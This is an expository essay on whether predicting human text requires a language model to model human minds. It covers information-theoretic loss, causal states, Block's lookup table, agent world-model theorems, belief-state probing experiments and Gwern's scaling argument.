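# Does predicting human text require modelling human minds, and could a language model then think any human thought?

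## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic first train the program only to make these predictions, using an enormous body of text, and then turn it into the assistant that the public knows. People wrote most of that text. What they wrote depended on what they believed, wanted and felt, and the text shows only some of this.

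Some researchers and essayists have used these facts to build an argument about machine thought. If people's words depend on their thoughts, a program that predicts the words very well may need a model of the thinking behind them. A program with a good enough model of human thinking might then be able to do that thinking itself, perhaps all of it. The argument draws on information theory, experiments on language models and the philosophy of mind, and a few terms must be defined exactly before anyone can test it.

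### How a model learns to predict

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. The model receives "I really like" and is scored on the probability it assigned to "chocolate".

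*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The model starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. For each token in a stretch of real text, the model computes probabilities from the preceding tokens. The training program scores those probabilities against the actual tokens. It then uses an algorithm called backpropagation to work out how each parameter affected the score, and shifts all of them slightly so that the model would give the same text a higher probability. The hope is that after many rounds, the regularities the model has learned will also help it predict new text.

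The score is the prediction loss: the average surprise of the true next token under the model's probabilities. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_T, it is

loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came, and the sum runs over all T tokens. A token with probability 1/8 costs 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. A token with probability 1/2 costs 1 bit, and a token the model was certain of costs nothing. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the total is 6 bits and the loss is 2 bits per token. Confident mistakes are expensive: a true token to which the model gave one chance in a thousand costs about 10 bits. Other names for the same quantity are cross-entropy and log-perplexity. Raschka computes it with natural logarithms instead of base 2, which changes the unit (3 bits become about 2.08) and nothing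 else.

Greene explains that a token's surprise is the smallest number of bits that can store it for someone who has the same model, so a good predictor is also a good compressor. Greene tested this with Qwen3, a family of language models that anyone can download. The version with 14 billion parameters compressed English news from 2026, published after the model's release, to about 0.60 bits per byte of the original, compared with 3.03 for the ordinary compression program gzip. These figures leave out the model itself, which is thousands of times larger than the file. The same model compressed James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, a novel in a half-invented language, to 1.87 bits per byte.

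### The entropy floor

The model's prediction loss might be higher on Joyce's writing because nobody could predict it well, or because this model predicts it badly. Information theory can separate these two causes exactly.

Call the process that produced the text, such as a person writing, the generator, and the system that assigns the probabilities the predictor. Suppose that, given everything written so far, the generator picks the next token x with probability q(x), while the predictor gives it probability p(x). Since −log₂ p(x) equals −log₂ q(x) plus log₂ (q(x)/p(x)), the expected loss splits into two sums:

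Σ q(x) × (−log₂ p(x)) = Σ q(x) × (−log₂ q(x)) + Σ q(x) × log₂ (q(x)/p(x))

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which depends only on the generator. The second is the predictor's shortfall, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictor's probabilities match the generator's exactly. Expected loss is the sum of the two, so no predictor can have an expected loss below the entropy. Even a predictor that used every pattern in the text would still have that much loss, because the rest can't be predicted from the context.

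Suppose a man sends half his letters to his family and always ends those with "love". The other half go to strangers and end equally often with "regards" and "yours". A predictor that ignores the body of the letter can do no better than to assign a probability of 1/2 to "love" and 1/4 to each of the other two, for an average loss of 1.5 bits. A predictor that infers from the body who will receive the letter has a loss of 0 bits on the family letters and 1 bit on the rest, which averages 0.5 bits. No predictor can do better than that, because nothing in the letters indicates whether he will write "regards" or "yours" to a stranger. The second predictor's average loss is 1 bit lower than the first's because it tracks the recipient, which the last word depends on.

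The argument about minds rests on this effect. Facts about a writer save bits, and training rewards whatever saves bits. A possible objection is that, in the example of the letters, the opening "Dear Mum" would save that bit just as well as any grasp of family feeling.

The formula is an idealisation, because it treats each word a writer chooses as a random draw in which some words are more likely than others. Measuring the loss gives only the sum of the two parts. Nobody knows the true entropy of human writing, so if the loss stops falling, it could have reached that entropy or got stuck some way above it.

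### Forward passes, base models and post-training

The network computes the probabilities for each token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. In the standard design the number of layers is fixed, so a token that is hard to predict gets no more steps than an easy one.

Models can overcome part of this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of it becomes input to the next forward pass. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that models were bad at doing many-step reasoning internally but quite good at it when they could "think out loud". He expected better models and special training to improve this further, and training on chains of thought has since become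 standard.

The training objective reveals little about what happens during a forward pass. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Evolution shaped humans to survive and reproduce, but a person doing a sum need not think about either. The essay's example is Anthropic's study of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on a curve coiled through six dimensions, and compares them by rotating the curves. "It only predicts the next token" therefore correctly describes the training task but leaves open whether the network contains anything like a model of a mind.

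A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training comes later and rewards the model for more than matching human text. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever scores well. According to Raschka, training on text prediction supplies knowledge and post-training gives the model access to it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's current chief scientist, emphasizes the first stage, writing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

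The difference affects what counts as evidence. Prediction loss measures only the base model, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, and it also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, and Mowshowitz sees little change in them between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He credits OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Among models that anyone can download, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a general capability score rises over time even when base-model loss stays the same, at about 52% of the pace of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Prediction may therefore explain only part of what a finished product can do.

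### The argument in five premises

Sutskever gave a short version of the first half of the argument in his 2023 interview with Patel. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction could only ever match human performance, Sutskever disagreed, saying that to predict the next token well, a system has to "understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He reasoned that compressing the statistics of text requires knowing what in the world produces them, which is people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. He said all of that "could be deduced from next-token prediction". He added that if such a model were asked what a person of far greater mental ability than anyone alive would do, it should be able to extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", a qualification that people who quote the line about underlying reality tend to omit.

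Other early statements concern the limit of language modelling, meaning what a model would have learned if its loss fell as low as possible. *The Limit of Language Models* starts from *Simulators*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. In the passages it quotes, Janus argues that such a model must be learning every pattern that language represents, including common-sense reasoning and the pursuit of goals, and that it would be more formidable than any single person it predicts.

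*The Limit of Language Models* adds the argument that a language model models the world because it models text, text models the world, and modelling is transitive. For example, "dogs are mammals" occurs more often in text than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are in fact mammals. The appeal to transitivity is shaky, since a copyist who can redraw a map line for line has modelled the map but may not know that blue means water. The essay still draws the bold conclusion that training to minimise loss on humanity's writing converges, in the limit, on strongly superhuman general intelligence.

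Put in order, with the missing steps supplied, the argument has five premises.

1. Human text records what people thought and did.
2. The best predictor of that text must model the minds that wrote it.
3. Training brings language models close enough to that best predictor.
4. A system that models a thought well enough to predict its expression can think that thought.
5. Every thought a human could think falls within that range.

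If all five hold, a language model could think any thought that a human being could think.

This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers quoted here states all of it. Sutskever's remarks support premises 1 and 2 and lean towards 5, but he did not say that a model could think any human thought. *The Limit of Language Models* comes closest. It goes beyond the conclusion by expecting superhuman ability, but it does not argue that predicting a thought means thinking it. It also allows that a model might predict the writing of conscious beings very accurately without any conscious being arising inside it.

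Supporters of premise 1 word it in ways that imply quite different things, although it sounds like a truism. A contributor to the online discussion *In what sense is predicting internet text “training [LLMs] on human thoughts”?* holds that text is literally an encoding of human thoughts, and that its gaps hardly matter because a learner with enough data can fill them in, much as a fraction of the pixels can be enough to reconstruct an image. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* uses the phrase "logs of human thoughts", which is more modest, since a ship's log records where the ship went but may not record why. The same essay quotes the writer Cleo Nardo, who says the whole universe wrote the internet and humans are merely the parts of it that touch the keyboard. Sutskever, talking to Patel again in November 2025 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, described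 the training data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". A projection loses information, and how much it loses matters a great deal to premise 5 but little to premise 1.

Premise 2 depends on the word "must". A model of a mind here means an internal state that tracks what a person believes, wants or intends, and that the system uses to predict what the person does. A state that correlates with someone's beliefs but plays no part in the prediction would not count. *Modern LLMs have tiny GPTs hidden inside them* (Chopra, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such states, which is that low loss on such varied text requires inferring its hidden causes. For example, a model does well on texts about thrown balls only if it has picked up that balls come down. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this idea to people, describing GPT-4's task as "to model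 what you were thinking". The premise still needs an argument, because the text sometimes contains a sign of the hidden cause, such as the letter-writer's "Dear Mum", and a model can predict from that sign without inferring the cause.

The claims before Premise 3 concern an ideal predictor, one with no shortfall, and they could be true even if nobody ever built one. Premise 3 concerns models that people can build, with a finite number of parameters, a finite supply of text and a fixed stack of layers. Writers on the subject easily slip from one kind of claim to the other. *The Limit of Language Models* avoids this by setting aside whether current designs can reach the limit and warning that the data and the architecture may keep a real model well short of it.

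Sutskever himself had grown more doubtful about the buildable version by 2025. He told Patel that a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and that models generalise dramatically worse than people. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's base-model loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. However, that loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, and the author's state of mind matters more in some other kinds of writing.

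Premise 4 moves the argument from modelling to thinking. Thinking a thought means having its content in mind and being able to draw consequences from it, not just recognising that someone else has it. An experienced copy editor at a physics journal may know exactly which phrase an author will write next but be unable to draw any consequences from the idea it expresses. Anyone who accepts premise 4 has to explain why a sufficiently good predictor could not be in the same position, or at what level of accuracy that would no longer be possible. Lower loss alone cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about whether predicting at a given level of accuracy amounts to thinking.

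Premise 5 covers every thought a human *could* think, including thoughts no one has had yet and thoughts people have had but never written down. Sutskever's imaginary person of great insight is relevant to the first group, because a model that can extrapolate to minds outside its data is not necessarily limited to the thoughts in that data. The second group is harder to account for. *The Limit of Language Models* concedes that most tacit knowledge, which people have without ever putting it into words, has probably never entered any text, although its author suspects that most useful purely mental work is eventually communicated in language. Covering most thoughts would be enough for nearly any practical purpose, but the conclusion is about any human thought, so it would be false if even one kind of thought left no usable trace in writing and a model could not reach it by extrapolation.

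The main counterargument is against premise 3. After a model has learned the easier patterns, its predictions may stop improving at exactly the point where doing better requires modelling people, with the loss still above the floor. More scale (more parameters, data and computation in a network of the same design) would then not be enough, and further improvement would require a change in architecture, such as reusing layers in a loop or adding lasting memory.

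## What ideal prediction of a text requires

Premise 2 holds that the best predictor of human text must model the minds that wrote it. Physicists studying how far anyone can predict a chaotic system developed an exact theory of what the best predictor must keep track of. The theory applies to any sequence of symbols, including text. It supports the premise only in part, because the best predictor must keep every distinction that affects what comes next but need not keep them in a form that resembles the process behind the text.

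### Causal states

When a reader assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text, remembering every word so far can't hurt, because no summary of the past contains more information about the future than the past itself does. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) prove this in *Computational Mechanics*. They note that keeping the whole past is unwieldy, and work out how much of it a predictor can forget without losing accuracy.

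Their answer uses an idea that James Crutchfield and Karl Young had introduced ten years earlier. Put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probability to every possible future, however long. Each such group is a causal state. In symbols, the pasts h and h′ belong to the same causal state when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′) for every future.

One can build the groups in stages. The first stage puts together all pasts that give the same odds for the next token. The second splits any group whose members give different odds for the next two tokens, the third does the same for the next three, and so on until no group needs splitting.

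A predictor that stores only the current causal state is as accurate as one that stores the entire past, and it needs less memory than any other equally accurate predictor. Shalizi and Crutchfield also prove that any equally accurate predictor must draw at least the same distinctions, with each of its states falling inside a single causal state except in cases of zero probability.

This theorem is the closest thing there is to a proof of premise 2. If two openings of a story leave different odds that the narrator is lying, and this makes some later sentence more likely after one opening than after the other, an ideal predictor must distinguish the two openings. But the theorem shows only which texts a predictor must tell apart. A causal state is a set of texts, and no part of it is labelled "belief" or "wish". The theory also uses "causal" in a very weak sense, in which one kind of event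 regularly follows another. Finally, the proofs assume a process whose statistics stay the same over time, which is only roughly true of human writing.

### A writer who may be misinformed

A small example shows how little a causal state can resemble a person. A writer makes a series of statements that a reader can check. An informed writer is right 90% of the time and a misinformed one 10% of the time, and at the start both are equally likely. Each right statement multiplies the odds that the writer is informed by 0.9/0.1, which is 9. After two right statements the odds are 81 to 1, so the probability that the writer is informed is 81/82. The probability that the next statement is right is then

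(81/82) × 0.9 + (1/82) × 0.1 = 73/82 ≈ 0.89

Before the first statement, the reader's expected loss is 1 bit. After two correct statements, the expected loss on the third is about 0.50 bits. A reader who knew that the writer was informed would have an expected loss of 0.47 bits, the lowest any predictor could achieve.

The calculation looks like a judgement about a mind, since the reader forms a view of what the writer knows and revises it as evidence comes in. Now imagine a clerk who has never heard of informed and misinformed writers. The clerk keeps a tally, adding one for each right statement and subtracting one for each wrong one, and reads the forecast off a card: 0.50 at zero, 0.82 at one, 0.89 at two, 0.18 at minus one. These are exactly the reader's forecasts. A wrong statement divides the odds by 9, just as a right one multiplies them by 9, so only the difference between the two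 counts matters. All sequences with the same tally have the same odds for every future, which makes the tally the causal state. (Strictly it is a transient one, because a long enough text would settle which kind of writer it is.)

The writer in this example has only two conditions, but the tally can be any whole number. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) argues that predicting data typically requires a much larger mechanism than generating it, because the predictor must also infer which state the generator is in.

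Whether the clerk's tally is a model of a mind depends on how strictly one defines the phrase. The tally arguably meets the definition given with premise 2, since it rises and falls with the probability that the writer is informed, and the clerk uses it to predict. But the same tally would work for a thermometer that may be faulty, or for a liar who knows the facts and states the opposite nine times out of ten, since the liar's text has the same statistics as the misinformed writer's. The tally tracks reliability, and this text shows nothing else about the writer's mind.

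Richer text would change that. Suppose the misinformed writer has an old railway timetable and the liar has a current one, and the opening pages contain some clue to which timetable is on the desk. The story then follows the writer to the station, where the misinformed writer arrives late and is baffled, while the liar catches the train. Two openings with the same tally now have different continuations, so the clerk will predict the station scene poorly. To do better, a predictor must keep information that distinguishes false belief from deceit, and some information about what the false belief was.

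The more of a person's conduct a text records, the harder it is to find a summary that can serve in place of a belief without being one. Premise 2 is therefore more likely to hold for novels and letters than for lists of right and wrong answers. This is only an argument from plausibility, because no theorem rules out a sufficiently clever tally for novels.

### Prediction by lookup table

A predictor could also be ideal without summarising anything. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by searching a stored list of every sensible exchange possible in a fixed time. Its conversation would be as good as a person's. Block thought the machine had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that any intelligence it displayed belonged to the people who wrote the list.

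The equivalent for prediction is a table with one row for every possible context, each row holding the correct probabilities for the next token. Such a table would reach the entropy floor just by looking up the matching row.

The table predicts as well as the causal states do, because each row falls inside one causal state, but it never merges rows that share a state. Twenty statements, each right or wrong, can form 2²⁰ combinations. For the writer in the example, the table therefore needs 1,048,576 rows to cover texts of that length, while the clerk's tally has only 21 possible values.

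For real text, the table would be too large to build. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and contexts of 50 tokens, which is a sentence or two, it would have 50,000⁵⁰ rows, or about 10²³⁵, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if only ten tokens made sense at each point and we left out the nonsense, 10⁵⁰ rows would remain. Nobody could fill them in by observation, because hardly any of those contexts has ever occurred.

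Block's table therefore refutes premise 2 as a claim about every conceivable ideal predictor, but not as a claim about predictors anyone could build. A real network has to treat many contexts alike, and it predicts well only if those contexts have similar futures. This need to compress is the real argument for models of minds, because a single description such as "she thinks the train leaves at nine" can stand in for an enormous number of differently worded contexts. But the network will still use a grouping that needs less capacity wherever one predicts equally well.

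### Theorems about regulators and agents

Premise 2 resembles a famous theorem in cybernetics, the study of control systems. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published it in 1970 under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. On a quick reading, the title seems to establish that success requires understanding.

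Conant and Ashby proved only that, among the regulators that keep the outcome as steady as possible, the simplest ones respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. "Model" here means only that the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees qualifies. So does a regulator that always does the same thing, if that is the best response in every state. The theorem is about control, not prediction, and it doesn't require the regulator to have a picture of the system that it could use for another purpose.

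Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger result in *General agents contain world models*. If an agent is competent at a wide range of goals that take several steps, one can work out its world model from its choices alone. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

The proof consists in offering the agent a choice of bets. Say the unknown quantity is the probability P that pressing a certain button opens a door. Give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. If it starts by moving left, the door must open on at most k of the next n presses, and if it starts by moving right, the door must open on more than k of them. A competent agent picks the likelier of the two. As k goes up, there comes a point where it switches from right to left, and that point gives away P. The error of the estimate is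 at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is now the greatest number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible. If P is 1/2 and the agent never falls short, goals with 201 sub-goals fix P to within 0.05. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if the bound holds for long enough goals.

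One obstacle to applying this theorem to language models and the writers they predict is that Richens and colleagues assume the agent can see its whole environment, and a model cannot see into a writer's mind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random, although random choices make the recovered estimates worse.

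A more serious obstacle is that the theorem applies only to agents that can pursue goals of more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect at securing immediate outcomes but incapable of anything else, its choices place no useful limits on the probabilities. A base model's training task doesn't require it to pursue any goals in the world, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem may well cover products that reinforcement learning has trained to finish long tasks, but it would then guarantee only a model of the environment in which those tasks take place, and that environment need not include anybody's mind.

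Here too, "contain" means only that someone could extract the estimates by querying the agent. By this standard, a lookup table that listed the best move for every goal would also contain a world model.

### Is predicting harder than writing?

A predictor may need more memory than the generator, as the clerk's tally showed. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky makes the bolder claim that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. The essay answers those who assume that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it.

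One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. A line might read "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list chose 89 and 97, multiplied them, and wrote the product first. To predict what follows "8633", a model has to find the factors. This is easy with two-digit primes. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them almost instantly, but no publicly known method can recover them from the product in a practical amount of time.

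Hashes are another example of this. A hash function turns a text into a short scrambled string, and is designed to be easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Anyone can write down a hash followed by the text it came from, but predicting the text from the hash requires reversing the function. News stories and the results sections of scientific papers are milder examples, because the writer only had to report what happened, while the predictor has to foresee it. Yudkowsky also mentions people's errors and made-up words. He concludes that it is "naked mathematical truth" that GPT's task is harder than being a human.

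Much of this depends on the order in which people write things down. In the discussion below the essay, Tom Shlomi points out that texts often give an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training data include chess games with the winner listed before the moves, a good enough predictor given "White wins" at the top might continue with better chess than any player in the data. Another commenter, titotal, was sceptical, arguing that a predictor trained on human games would use its capacity to model how grandmasters play, whereas a chess engine puts all of it into winning.

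The entropy floor doesn't reflect how much computation prediction takes. In the list of primes, the factors after "8633" have no entropy, because only one pair fits. Yet a predictor that can't factor, and assigns equal probability to each of the 21 two-digit primes, has a loss of about 4.4 bits on the first factor. The definition of a causal state likewise ignores the computation needed to work out which state a text is in. An ideal predictor in this sense has unlimited computing power, and premise 2 describes what such a predictor would do.

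Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, based his reply on this gap. He agreed that GPT is best seen as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human, but he doubted that we can learn much about any actual model from the difficulty of perfect prediction. In his example, two people play rock-paper-scissors, and one sees an encrypted version of the other's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and wins a third of the time has done nothing difficult. This player's loss stays at about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3), possibly for ever, while the minimum is 0 bits. Christiano guessed that reaching GPT-4's actual loss on GPT-4's task is probably much easier than matching a human at the human task. He also distinguished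 thinking in order to predict a person from thinking by means of predicting one, which matters for premise 4.

Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objected to the comparison because human brains also predict their sensory input, and the difficulty of doing that perfectly has no upper limit either. His example is a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs particle, a job that requires a brain to predict the combined results of a vast number of particle collisions. People and language models differ in the data they predict, their design and their limits, but both have limited computation to use on reducing their errors, and trying to predict lottery numbers would waste it.

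Nobody in this exchange disputes that the training task allows a model to surpass people. The participants disagree about what follows for a model with limited computing resources, and Kulveit's point supports premise 2 in some cases and counts against it in others. He suggests that emulating the process that led to a systematic error is often the way to predict it with the least computation. A predictor that did so would have something like the person's reasoning inside it. In other cases, an inhuman shortcut will take less computation. Mathematics alone can't settle which one a network will find, so researchers have had to look inside trained networks.

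### Belief states inside small transformers

Shai and colleagues trained networks on data from hidden Markov models simple enough that they could calculate the ideal predictor's state at every step. These models move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state, which the observer can update by Bayes' rule after every token, just as the reader updated the odds on the informed writer.

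One of the processes, called Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief state is then three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer visits form a fractal. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, only to predict the next token. For each input, they recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer and looked for a linear formula to convert them into the ideal observer's beliefs. The converted numbers reproduced the fractal when plotted in the triangle.

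The researchers checked that the pattern was not an artifact of the formula. When they fitted the formula to 20% of the inputs, it worked about equally well on the other 80%. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

The researchers used another process to test whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token. This process emits two random bits, then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. Some of its 36 belief states give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later tokens, and the network represented these states differently. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. The full pattern appeared only when the researchers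 combined the network's internal states from all the layers.

Shai and colleagues explain that a difference in the earlier text that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, so a network that discards the difference will predict that later token less well. Under the theory of causal states, keeping such differences is a strict requirement for a recurrent network, which carries a fixed amount of memory from token to token. Transformers can go back to the earlier text at each step, so the claim that they also keep these differences is a hypothesis, which the experiment supports.

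The result is too weak to establish premise 2. Another researcher built a transformer by hand that solves the three-bit task perfectly without storing beliefs in this linear form, so ideal prediction doesn't require the arrangement that training found. Premise 2 also requires that the network use the beliefs it encodes, which Shai and colleagues did not test. Their processes had only three to five hidden states, while a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than any network has room for.

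Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, ran the test on text closer to real writing. Jerpelea had the language model Gemma write 400,000 short documents while nudging its internal activity in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbouring direction on a ring, and the text still looked ordinary. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on these documents alone. A linear formula applied to the new network's internal numbers could be used to identify the active direction 58% of the time. An ideal observer with full knowledge of the set-up was right 76% of the time, and guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

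Most of this success did not depend on learning how the hidden variable moves. A comparison network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random to any of the other seven, reached 52% on the same documents. But only the network trained on the ring represented the eight directions in their true order, which matched its internal arrangement better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. So learning to predict fairly natural text led a network to track a hidden variable and learn how it moves, though imperfectly, and that variable was a nudge to a machine's activity rather than a writer's belief.

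Jerpelea also describes a follow-up by Shai and others on data with several hidden variables. The transformer tracked each variable in its own nearly independent part of the network's internal space. This takes far less space than a single belief state covering every combination of the variables, and a network might handle the many things that vary in human text in the same way.

Full-sized language models appear to do something similar, without following Bayes' rule exactly. In an experiment from *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model read 1,000 numbers scattered around 300 and then, without warning, numbers scattered around 700. Its forecasts soon centred on the new average, but their spread took longer to settle.

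An exact Bayesian forecast must also equal the average of its possible next values, weighted by their probabilities, a property that is easy to check. In the example, the forecast is 0.82 after the writer makes one right statement. It will next rise to 0.89 with probability 0.82 or fall to 0.50 with probability 0.18, which averages to 0.82. A forecaster who expects the forecast to drift in a known direction should have moved it already. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Falck and colleagues in which the language models of the time broke this rule.

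### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the belief-state experiments, the internal states researchers found matched the process that generated the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) report a case without such a match. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens of planetary positions from 10 million solar systems, all simulated using Newton's laws. The model's predictions for solar systems it had never seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

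To test whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet, then had it predict the forces they had left out. A model that had learned the law should need few examples. Given 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. The researchers then ran the same kind of test on thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method that started from the true positions, velocities and masses recovered the correct law every time.

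A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so an ideal predictor of orbits has no reason to record it. Asking the predictor for the force on the planet, which is proportional to that mass, might therefore seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by revealing two forces from each test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out, but the model still failed.

The researchers saw something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games nearly always ranked a legal move as most likely. When the researchers trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This resembles the coarsest stage in constructing causal states, where pasts are grouped together if they give the same prediction for the next token. Earlier studies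 had found the state of the board encoded inside Othello networks. Together, these results suggest that a network can encode a state without relying on it when learning a new task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the earlier team had turned space into tokens. That team had divided each axis into 7,000 bins, and at the start of training the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones. It never formed an accurate map of space. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use.

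Given 100 past positions, the network fitted an ellipse, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had. A linear formula could extract the ellipse's dimensions from the network's internal numbers almost perfectly (an R² of about 0.998), but the forces only roughly (about 0.9). Given just two positions, the forces could be extracted almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse's dimensions less accurately. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they give a planet's location and velocity.

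The network that fitted ellipses predicted better because using a long run of positions evens out the noise, which a calculation from the last two can't do. So with plenty of context, lower prediction error went with a geometric description of the orbit rather than with the mechanism that produced it. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that had learned the forces would handle situations quite unlike its training data.

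Language models also have long contexts. A thousand words by one writer are something like a long arc of an orbit, and a predictor may do very well by continuing the writer's tone, subject and turns of phrase, without working out what the writer believes. This method would do worst where the writer learns something new and changes their mind, and a model of the writer's beliefs would improve prediction most in those passages.

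## What falling prediction error shows about thinking

Premise 3 is that training brings language models close to the best possible predictor, and therefore to whatever gains come from tracking a writer's beliefs. The premise fails if lower loss doesn't produce anything like thought, or produces it only at losses nobody can reach. Two essayists disagreed about this in 2020 and 2021, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that help judge between them.

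### What a model learns as its loss falls

The essayist Gwern made an optimistic case, called the pretraining thesis, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written just after OpenAI released GPT-3. Gwern argues that human writing relies on logic, cause and effect, history and much else that writers never spell out. A model learns the easy patterns first, so removing its remaining errors increasingly requires understanding.

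Gwern illustrates this with a model's prediction loss, measured in bits per character. The numbers are rough and come from watching small networks learn to predict text one character at a time.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned by then |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: all 256 possible bytes seem equally likely |
| about 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, plus plurals and punctuation |
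| under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 | Enough about word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and genres, so that a few sentences at a time sound human |

The early steps reduce prediction error by whole bits per character, while the later ones reduce it by almost nothing. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that hasn't learned to link names to pronouns gives "he" and "she" a probability of 1/2 each, so its error on the pronoun is 1 bit. A model that always gets the pronoun right removes that error, but averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the improvement is about 0.014 bits per character, which Gwern gives as under 0.02.

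Subtler mistakes add even less to prediction error. For example, a model may write that someone is alive and, ten sentences later, that the same person is dead. Gwern estimates that removing errors of this kind lowers prediction error by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character, or about 1 bit in every 1,700 words. Gwern concludes that these last small reductions reflect the deepest abilities, including reasoning, common sense and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The essay's example is a scene in a novel in which a dozen people at dinner scheme against each other as they talk.

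Gwern argues that training eventually favours general methods over shortcuts such as memorisation. A network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first it memorises. But the internet contains far more sums than that, and eventually memorising them would take more space than the general method. Block's lookup table is likewise impossible to build because it would need too many entries. Gwern expects networks to move from memorising to general methods in reasoning too, provided the model is large enough and the text varied enough.

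The loss function penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a model can lower its error a lot just by hedging. Suppose a model is sure that a character is dead and gives the word "alive" a probability of 1/1000. If "alive" comes next, the model's loss is about 10 bits. The loss would be 1 bit for a model that has no idea and gives "dead" and "alive" a probability of 1/2 each, and close to zero for a model that has followed the story. Hedging therefore removes about nine of the ten bits, and following the story removes only one more.

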